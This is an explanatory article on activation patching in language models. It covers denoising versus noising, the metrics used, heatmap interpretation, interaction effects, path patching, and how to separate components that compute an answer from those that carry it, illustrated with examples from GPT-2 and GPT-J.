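# What activation patching results show, and do not show, about how a model works

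## How activation patching measures the effect of one part of a model

Activation patching is a method for studying the inside of a neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one of its internal states with the value that state had on another input, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, and researchers use it mostly on language models. Other names for it include causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

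People draw different conclusions from activation patching results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims", while purely observational tools yield correlations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They point out that a researcher can identify a real causal pathway but miss others behind the same behaviour, or can validate a mechanism but still fail to control the behaviour through it. Both positions are defensible because "causal claim" can mean several things. Telling these meanings apart requires knowing what the experiment measures and which parts of a language model can be patched.

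### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that is often used in this research, splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the token at each position in the sequence. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Finally, it converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

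Between the embedding and the final scores, each position has a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer, and these take the current sum as input and add their own outputs to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. A vector from the middle of the stream contains the sum of everything the earlier layers added at that position, so patching it copies all of those contributions at once.

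Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, mixes the vectors there using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. So information can move only forward in the text, as from "Needle" to "city of".

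An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are the layer's neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues give the usual account, in which heads route and combine information, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Part of the evidence they cite for fact retrieval is a patching study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), so using this account to judge that study's findings would be circular.

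### One experiment, step by step

A researcher can patch the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one attention head or MLP layer, or something as small as a neuron. The procedure is the same in each case and takes three runs of the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

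1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands, and the researcher saves its internal states. The probability of "Seattle" as the next token is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the four tokens in "The Space Needle". The rest of the sentence is intact, but most of the information about which landmark it names is gone. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
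3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the noised prompt once more and, at one chosen place, overwrites the state with the one saved from the clean run. All later computation proceeds as normal from the altered state. Then the researcher reads off the probability of "Seattle" again.

The patching effect is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

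Suppose a patch raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.50. The effect is (0.50 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54, so the patch restored a little over half of the probability that the noise removed. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the probability, and an effect of 1 means the patch fully restored it.

Scores can also fall below 0. In GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues found that restoring clean states before the last token of the subject tended to make the right answer less likely. Scores are useful only when the formula's denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is large enough. Meng and colleagues found that with much weaker noise, the corrupted run did nearly as well as the clean one, so too little probability was lost to distinguish the effects of different states.

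Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, prefer to measure the output by the logit difference rather than by probability. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a particular wrong one, and they apply the same formula to it. They also prefer to corrupt the prompt by swapping the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. For example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and they look for states that shift the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris".

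The score reflects only the differences between the two inputs, which is easier to see with a swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that represent the language. Patching between prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" finds the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the model recalls. A component that only helps to make the answer a place name would score about zero on the Louvre test, even if the model did much worse without it.

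### Denoising and noising

The Space Needle experiment is an example of denoising, which puts a clean state into a corrupted run. The opposite procedure, noising, puts a corrupted state into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears, as (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). Denoising tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

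Denoising and noising the same component can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) in which A and B both feed C, and C determines the output. If C needs both inputs, denoising A alone does not restore the output, because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, denoising A alone restores the output, while noising A alone has no effect, because B is still clean.

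Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved more generally that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the toy circuit, with an output of 0 or 1, the interaction term for A is +1 when C needs both inputs and −1 when it needs only one.

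The size of the term in a real model depends on the task. The same researchers ranked all the attention heads in several models by each method and compared the rankings. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For a task in GPT-2 XL that requires a later year to complete a date range, it was 0.10, close to no agreement. A report of a "patching effect" that doesn't give the direction therefore leaves out a good part of the result.

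### From single scores to a heatmap

Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every combination of token position and layer, then arrange the scores in a grid with positions along one side, layers along the other, and darker cells for larger effects. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens and GPT-J has 28 layers, so a full map of the model's residual stream would take 252 patched runs. Separate maps can show the effects of patching MLP outputs and attention outputs. Maps of individual attention heads commonly have layers along one side and heads along the other.

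Some cells are dark because of how the method works. Restoring the final layer's state at the last position always gives a score of 1, since the model reads its output directly from that state. A cell may also cover more than its label indicates. In Hase and colleagues' map for the Space Needle, each cell shows the effect of restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers together.

### Where the method came from

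The statistics behind patching come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the direct effect of a treatment from its effect through some intermediate step. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Part of the drug's total effect therefore comes from the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps.

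Researchers studying gender bias in GPT-2 found that after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change ran through a given neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set only that neuron to the value it had in the sentence about the man. They used a related test on pronouns for attention heads, and found that changing 10 well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144.

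Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same operation for a stricter test, which checks whether a network follows a hypothesized algorithm. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers first computes x + y, holds the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, they would run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output has to be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network has to give the predicted number for every pair of inputs, not just shift in roughly the right direction, and the location that is supposed to hold z has to pass its own version of the test.

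### What Meng and colleagues found

In the best-known patching experiment, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual statements that the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They added noise to the subject of each statement, then restored clean states one location at a time. They called this procedure causal tracing. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, a gap of 18.6 percentage points before rounding.

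They found large effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, as they had expected. They also found an unexpected second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Space Needle"). Restoring the single residual-stream state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, or about 47% of the gap. To see which components contributed to this effect, they restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. For both figures, they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring the output of a single layer generally had a negligible effect.

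A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers play a causal role. The researchers restored a clean state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values so the restored state could not change them. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. The early state's effect on the answer evidently depends on something in the middle MLP layers.

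Meng and colleagues inferred from this that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties of it that the model memorised in training. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They located the stored facts in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

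The tracing supports the overall pattern better than it supports the claim about storage. The pattern held on average in several models, from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, though individual facts departed from it. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". The claim about storage concerns the model's weights, but tracing changes activations. Meng and colleagues recognised this and tried to address it by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. Hase and colleagues later disputed the bearing of that test on the tracing results.

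### What people conclude from a high score

Suppose the clean state at "le" in some middle layer scores 0.54. Someone might make at least five claims about this score, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. *The state matters for this contrast.* On this prompt, with this corruption, restoring the state brings back about half of the lost probability. A properly run experiment supports this by itself. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) places patching results in this class, claims that a component causally supports a behaviour, and keeps them apart from claims that the network matches some higher-level model.

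2. *The information is present here.* Which information, though? The state could carry the city, the identity of the landmark, or just enough of the name for later layers to look up the rest. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, moved a state from the word "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they decoded that same state directly into words, "France" came first and "Paris" third. To narrow it down, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that vary one property at a time. There is also a risk that the patch works by an artificial route: *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are dormant in normal operation.

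3. *This component computes it.* A residual-stream state holds the work of every earlier layer at its position, and an attention head may only pass on what it found somewhere else. Support for this claim has to separate what a component's own weights add from what arrives in its input. The experiment with frozen MLP outputs was a step in that direction.

4. *This is the algorithm.* A list of important components does not specify what each one does or how they fit together. Geiger and colleagues would require a stated hypothesis that predicts the output of every swap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, asks for a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, removing the components destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all of this carries over to new examples.

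5. *This is the place to intervene.* Someone who wants to change the model's answer to "Portland" needs to know how well the change works at this site compared with others, and what else it disturbs. Even a correct account of the algorithm leaves that open. Nor is it enough to make the change at the located site and see that it works, because, as Hase and colleagues observe, such an experiment does not show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere in the network.

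## Reading a patching heatmap

A grid of several hundred coloured cells is easy to misread, even when it is used to support only the weakest of these claims, that a state matters for one particular contrast. Papers differ in whether large effects appear dark or bright, so here a cell is called strong when its score is well away from 0 and blank when its score is close to 0.

### One circuit, two maps

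Heimersheim and Nanda offer a made-up circuit to practise on. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and only two components do any work:

- Attention head L0H0 (head 0 of layer 0) copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
- Neuron L1N42 (neuron 42 of layer 1) takes the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the score of "Prize".

The corrupted prompt is a pair of random English words. Patching each part in turn gives these results:

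| Patched part | Noising: does the corrupted state break the answer? | Denoising: does the clean state restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | Yes | No |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Yes | No |
| Output of head L0H0 | Yes | No |
| Output of neuron L1N42 | Yes | Yes |

The noising map has four strong cells and the denoising map has one, although the circuit is the same. The neuron needs both words, so corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Restoring the neuron's output does bring it back, because the researcher saved that output from a run in which both words were right. In general, a state saved late in the clean run already reflects the results of the earlier components that feed it, so restoring it can recover the answer while all of those components remain corrupted.

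The maps change again if only one word differs between the prompts. If the corrupted prompt replaces "Nobel" but keeps "Peace", denoising head L0H0 now restores the answer, because "Peace" is already in place. If the corrupted prompt instead replaces "Peace" but keeps "Nobel", the head copies the same embedding in both runs, so patching its output has no effect in either direction, even though the model needs the head to produce "Prize".

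### What a blank cell leaves open

A blank cell means that patching did not change the output, though people tend to read it as "not involved". One possible cause is that "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere", as Lincroft and colleagues explain in their introduction for non-experts. Another is that the state carries the same essential information in both runs, as with head L0H0.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through an example called indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The heatmap is blank in every layer at positions before the changed word, because the two runs are identical there. It also doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, or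 that the sentence calls for the person who receives the bag.

Nanda regards this as the purpose of the design. A language model does many things at once on any sentence, and using a pair of similar prompts holds most of them fixed, which isolates the choice between the two names. The map therefore shows only how the model picks the name, given that it is already doing this task on sentences like these.

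Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, states the point algebraically for an idealised network whose output is the sum of its components' contributions. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while removing it changes the output by its whole contribution on one input. A component that contributes 5 on both inputs therefore scores 0 under patching, even though removing it lowers the output by 5.

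You can test a blank cell by changing the contrast. Zhang and Nanda did this for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses on the John and Mary task. Three of these, the name mover heads, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but just one name mover, L9H9. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the two names in the first clause, they detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. L9H9 was the only helpful head to appear in both maps.

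The metric can also leave a cell blank. GPT-2 small has two negative name mover heads, which push towards the wrong name. In the first of those experiments, the right name had a probability of about 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its score was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant −0.027 or lower. Head L11H10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected. They did detect it with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

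Under noising, a backup component may also take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually make up only part of the loss, around 70% in one study, so the original component tends to look weaker than it is without disappearing.

### A sufficient state may not be necessary

A strong denoising score shows that a state is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Nanda considers sufficiency stronger evidence than necessity, and there is reason to agree, since many kinds of damage can break an answer.

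Suppose two components add their contributions to a score, and the model answers correctly whenever the sum is positive. Each contributes 3 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted input, so the sums are 6 and −2. Restoring one clean contribution in the corrupted run gives 3 − 1 = 2, which brings back the right answer. Removing one contribution from the clean run leaves 3, so the answer stays right. Khemais shows how to construct such cases with two or more components, where patching any one component flips the decision but removing any one does not. This happens without a backup component, because each clean contribution is more than enough to make the sum positive. Researchers who see the same combination in a real model often suspect that a backup has compensated for the removed component.

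Noising can test whether a component is necessary, but only if the researcher checks the answer as well as the score. In the example, noising one component lowers the sum from 6 to 2, which is half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This would appear as a strong cell in the heatmap, but the answer changes only when both components are noised together.

### Why the cells do not add up

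Each patching effect is a share of a gap, but the effects in a map need not add up to 100%. In the noising map of the Nobel Peace Prize circuit, four cells would each have an effect of 100%. Residual-stream maps count the same information many times because a state in layer 10 contains most of what was in the state at the same position in layer 9.

The effects of separate components don't have to add up to their combined effect either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on the date-range task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". They disabled an MLP layer by replacing its output with an average over prompts in which the first year ends in 01. Disabling MLP layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and disabling MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but disabling both layers lowered the logit difference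 by 1.107. Each layer partly compensates when the other is disabled, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

The error can also go the other way. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for the John and Mary task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those heads with outputs from prompts about unrelated people, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working, and corrupting them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Single-head scores would not reveal this, so testing a claim about a group of components requires patching the whole group together.

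### Windows, noise and the height of a peak

Each cell in Meng and colleagues' MLP maps covers ten layers, and neighbouring cells share nine of them. The map would therefore look smooth even if the individual layers had very different effects.

Zhang and Nanda checked how much of the peak comes from patching several layers together. They patched each MLP layer individually, summed the single-layer effects across each window, and compared the sums with the effects of patching the windows jointly. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The single-layer map had only a weak peak at layer 15. They suggest that restoring several layers at once may block corrupted information that would otherwise get in between them, or that the layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone. Under either explanation, the measured effect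 is that of the whole window, not of any one layer in it. They recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

The type of corruption also changes the peak. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but it nearly disappeared when they swapped in a different subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They don't go so far as to call the noise results illusory, and for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave sharper peaks than noise did.

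Some evidence suggests that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On normal John and Mary prompts, the name mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, that weight falls to 0.26, and the wrong name gets 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). A component can therefore score low in a noised run because the parts of the model that depend on it have stopped working normally.

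Even the importance of the last subject token, which is central to Meng and colleagues' account, depends on the metric. For windows of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt with a swap, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

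### Cells that have to be strong

In Nanda's residual-stream map for the John and Mary prompts, the early layers have strong cells only at the second "John". Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the last token, "to", and stays there up to the final layer.

The strong cells at both ends of this pattern follow from the set-up, so any model that can do the task would have them, whatever its method. Before the first layer, the changed name is the only difference between the two runs, so restoring that position restores everything. After the last layer, the last position always scores 1.

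The new finding is in the middle of the map, where the information moves directly from the changed name to the last token, mostly within two layers, without passing through "gave", "the" or "bag". This showed researchers where to look, and they found the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8.

Nanda warns that the map shows where the model holds information about the second name, but not what the model does with it. In GPT-2 small, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and the S-inhibition heads carry that result to the end. A model that instead carried the name itself to the end and checked there whether it was a repeat would produce the same map.

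The factual maps should be read the same way. If a researcher adds noise to "The Space Needle", the map must have strong cells somewhere in those words in the early layers and at the prompt's last token in the late layers. Only the strong cells in the middle layers at the subject's last token were a discovery.

### An average over prompts

A heatmap from a single pair of prompts reflects accidents of wording, which is a good reason to average over many prompts. For example, "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda found that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", a third of the total logit difference of 3 on this task. This bias cancels out in the average if the researcher also runs each pair with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped.

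But the average may describe few of the individual prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that for 22 of the 26 heads in the John and Mary circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. Name mover head L10H0, for example, raised the logit difference by 0.821 on average, with a confidence interval of ±0.065. The interval is narrow because there were 1,000 prompt pairs, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.05. If the effects followed a bell curve, the head would have lowered the logit difference on roughly one pair in five. The map for a single fact can also differ from the average map, which matters to anyone choosing where to edit that fact.

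Some of the variation is systematic. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a fast approximation to patching to score the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They did this separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which used several sentence templates. The resulting circuits fell into two groups according to template, with large overlaps within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made singular verbs more likely when patched on another. An average over both groups would describe a circuit that the model may not use on any sentence.

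Different maps can still come from the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but those connections worked about equally well on both kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the extraction on equally common tokens also gave different circuits.

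Low overlap is therefore weak evidence by itself, including for Wu and colleagues' two groups. Their reversed-verb case is stronger evidence because it concerns what the circuit does, but it is only one case. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other condition's prompts. Their own procedure detected a real difference when they trained small models to follow two separate rules.

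### Does a higher score mean a more important component?

Researchers commonly rank components by score and study those at the top. The ranking depends on the direction of patching, because of the interaction term that separates noising from denoising. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' notation, for a component M:

NIE = PIE + INT

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising effect, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the noising effect. Both are in logits here rather than shares of the gap. INT is how much M's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

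In these experiments, the corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but replaced all the names. Restoring name mover head L9H9 in the corrupted run, for example, raises the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head's effect is about 89% smaller when the other components run on the clean prompt. The table gives the effects in logits for five heads, with their ranks among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

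| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L5H5 | Induction: helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

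L8H6 ranks first under noising but 133rd under denoising. It acts through the name movers, and the corrupted prompt contains neither John nor Mary, so patching L8H6 alone into that run has little effect. The name movers show the reverse pattern. L9H6, for example, ranks second under denoising but looks harmful under noising. L10H7 ranks last in both lists because its effect is negative, but that effect is among the largest in the model. Researchers looking for influential heads should therefore sort by absolute size rather than from highest to lowest.

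The sign of the interaction gives some indication of a head's role, but not a reliable one. A negative value suggests that other heads can do the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by disabling the three name movers and remeasuring four supposed backup heads with negative interactions. Three of the four had about the same effect as before. Another backup, L10H2, had an interaction close to zero (−0.07), but its noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled. Researchers still have to disable components in combination to learn which ones cover for each other.

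How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts and the model. The rank correlation of 0.996 was for subject–verb agreement. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all of them. In GPT-2 medium, the replacement gave 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a bound that helps to explain this:

|INT| ≤ (change in M's output) × (change in everything that bypasses M) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

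Both changes are measured between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the interaction is small when the prompts are similar. If the later computation is linear over the relevant range, it has no curvature, so the interaction is zero.

The closest prompts available also hide the most. When the two names are exchanged, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including L5H5, which ranks second when all the names are replaced. Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise measuring and reporting the interaction rather than trying to eliminate it, because it indicates how far a component's score depends on the state of everything else.

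### What to report with a map

Six details are enough to guard against most of these misreadings. A reader can look for them in a paper, and an author can put them in the caption.

1. *The contrast.* Give both prompts in full. Whatever they share is outside the test, and the result holds for prompts of this kind only.
2. *The patched object.* Name the kind of state (residual stream, head output, MLP output or neuron) and say whether the scores come from real patches. Nanda's attribution patching estimates every cell from two forward passes and one backward pass, using gradients. It works reasonably well for small parts such as head outputs and badly for whole residual-stream states.
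3. *The direction.* Say whether the map comes from noising or denoising. For any component that the conclusion depends on, give both scores.
4. *The window.* State how many layers each cell covers, and include the single-layer map if the answer is more than one.
5. *The metric.* A patch that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The logit difference avoids this but can reward simple damage. If it is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that leaves the model indifferent between the names scores 0.5. Checking the two answers separately reveals whether the right one actually gained.
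6. *The spread.* Give the number of prompts and the standard deviation across them, and break the scores down by template if there are several.

The caption for L9H9 could read: "Patching only the output of head L9H9 in GPT-2 small changed the logit difference by 2.58 (SD 1.18) when denoising and 0.29 (SD 0.60) when noising. We used exact patching on 1,000 John-and-Mary prompts, each paired with a prompt that had the same template and new names."

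## Telling parts that compute an answer from parts that pass it on

A researcher can measure the effect of head L9H9 exactly and still not know whether the head works out which name is right or only delivers it to the output. A carrier is a state or component that holds or passes on information produced earlier in the network, while a computing component uses its own weights to produce that information from its input. Patching either one can have a large effect, because a patch replaces a state along with the results of all the earlier computation that went into it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) argues that patching therefore can't distinguish a component that extracts new information from one that passes along what it received.

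### A chain of three parts

Suppose a small network completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" using three parts in a row:

- The *lookup*, an MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, takes in the identity of the landmark. It outputs +1 if the landmark is in Seattle and −1 if it is in Rome.
- The *copier*, an attention head, moves that number unchanged to the last position.
- The *booster*, an MLP layer at the last position, multiplies the number by 4. The result is the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Rome".

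Each part reads only the output of the one before it. On the clean prompt, the three outputs are 1, 1 and 4. On a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, they are −1, −1 and −4. If a researcher restores the lookup's output in the corrupted run, the copier passes on 1 and the booster outputs 4. Restoring the copier's output also makes the booster output 4, and restoring the booster's output sets the result to 4 directly. In every case:

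effect = (4 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 1.0

Noising also gives 1.0 for all three parts, so patching in both directions doesn't distinguish them. Only the lookup contains the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The copier would move any number, and the booster would multiply it.

Patching a real model can produce a score of 1.0 even when the model doesn't look up the fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports an experiment with prompts that give the name of the user's dog, Pepper in one run and Rocky in the other, and then ask for it. Patching the residual stream at the position of the name recovered the whole change in the answer, up to the late layers, while patching at the word "dog" in the question recovered none of it. The model only had to carry the name from where the prompt gave it.

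Four further tests can help to separate carriers from computing components. This is what they would give on the chain:

| Test | Lookup | Copier | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the input, but keep the output corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch only the direct connection to the final score | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Change the landmark but not the city | Only the input changes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
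| Inspect the weights | Turns a landmark into a city | Returns the same number | Multiplies by 4 |

### Patching the input as well as the output

The easiest follow-up is to patch a component's input as well as its output. If both have a large effect, the researcher restores the input again but holds the component's output at its corrupted value. Any remaining effect must come through paths that bypass the component.

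Information cannot bypass any part of the chain, so the score drops to 0 for all three parts and the test does not distinguish them. The test is more useful for an MLP layer in a transformer, because the residual stream runs past the layer at the same position. If the answer is already in the stream, it reaches later layers even when the MLP output stays corrupted.

When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs, the low-layer states lost their effect. This suggests that those states held information the MLP layers still had to process, while the higher-layer states already carried the result.

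The test can miss a component that computes the answer if another component can substitute for it, because freezing only one of them changes little. It can also make a component that only amplifies the answer look like one that retrieves it. If the answer is already in the residual stream but too weak to determine the output without amplification, freezing the amplifying component removes most of the effect.

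### Patching single connections

Ordinary patching lets the new state affect everything after it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. To patch the connection from a sender to a receiver, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save the internal states.
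2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered prompt, holding all other attention heads at their original values. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt again, changing only the receiver's input to the saved value. Let everything after the receiver proceed as normal, and measure the output.

When the receiver is the final score, the result is the sender's direct effect on the score. In the chain, only the booster has a direct effect. With the booster as the receiver, the same procedure identifies the copier, and with the copier as the receiver, it identifies the lookup.

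Wang and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 small in this way on the John and Mary task. They first patched the connection from each head to the logits and found that the name movers and negative name movers had the strongest direct effects. They then patched the connections from each head to the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

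Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the signal.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test whole hypotheses. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds all the others from an unrelated text. The score compares the resulting change in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, with a baseline:

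proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change if none of the paths under study matter)

They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head finds the earlier "N" and copies what came next, "athan". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer records at "athan" that the previous token was "N", and the induction head uses that record to find "athan".

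In a two-layer model with no MLP layers, the paths in this account explained 28.2% of the effect of two induction heads. Adding paths through other first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, so more than half of the effect still depended on paths outside the expanded account.

Path patching shows the order of the parts, but not which of them computes the answer. For example, the booster has the only direct effect on the score but contains no information about landmarks. In Wang and colleagues' version, a "direct" path may run through MLP layers, which could do some of the computation.

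Information can also reach the answer position indirectly, through other tokens. In the experiment with the dog's name, blocking the answer position's attention to "Pepper" removed only 59% of the benefit of having the name in the prompt. According to *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, the rest travelled through intermediate tokens.

### Changing the subject but not the answer

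Swapping the Space Needle for the Colosseum changes both the landmark and the city, so a state that identifies the landmark can have the same effect as one that holds the city. A researcher can tell the two apart by swapping in Pike Place Market instead, which is also in Seattle. This changes the lookup's input but leaves its output at +1, and the inputs and outputs of the copier and the booster stay the same. A component computes the answer if its input varies with the subject but its output varies only with the answer.

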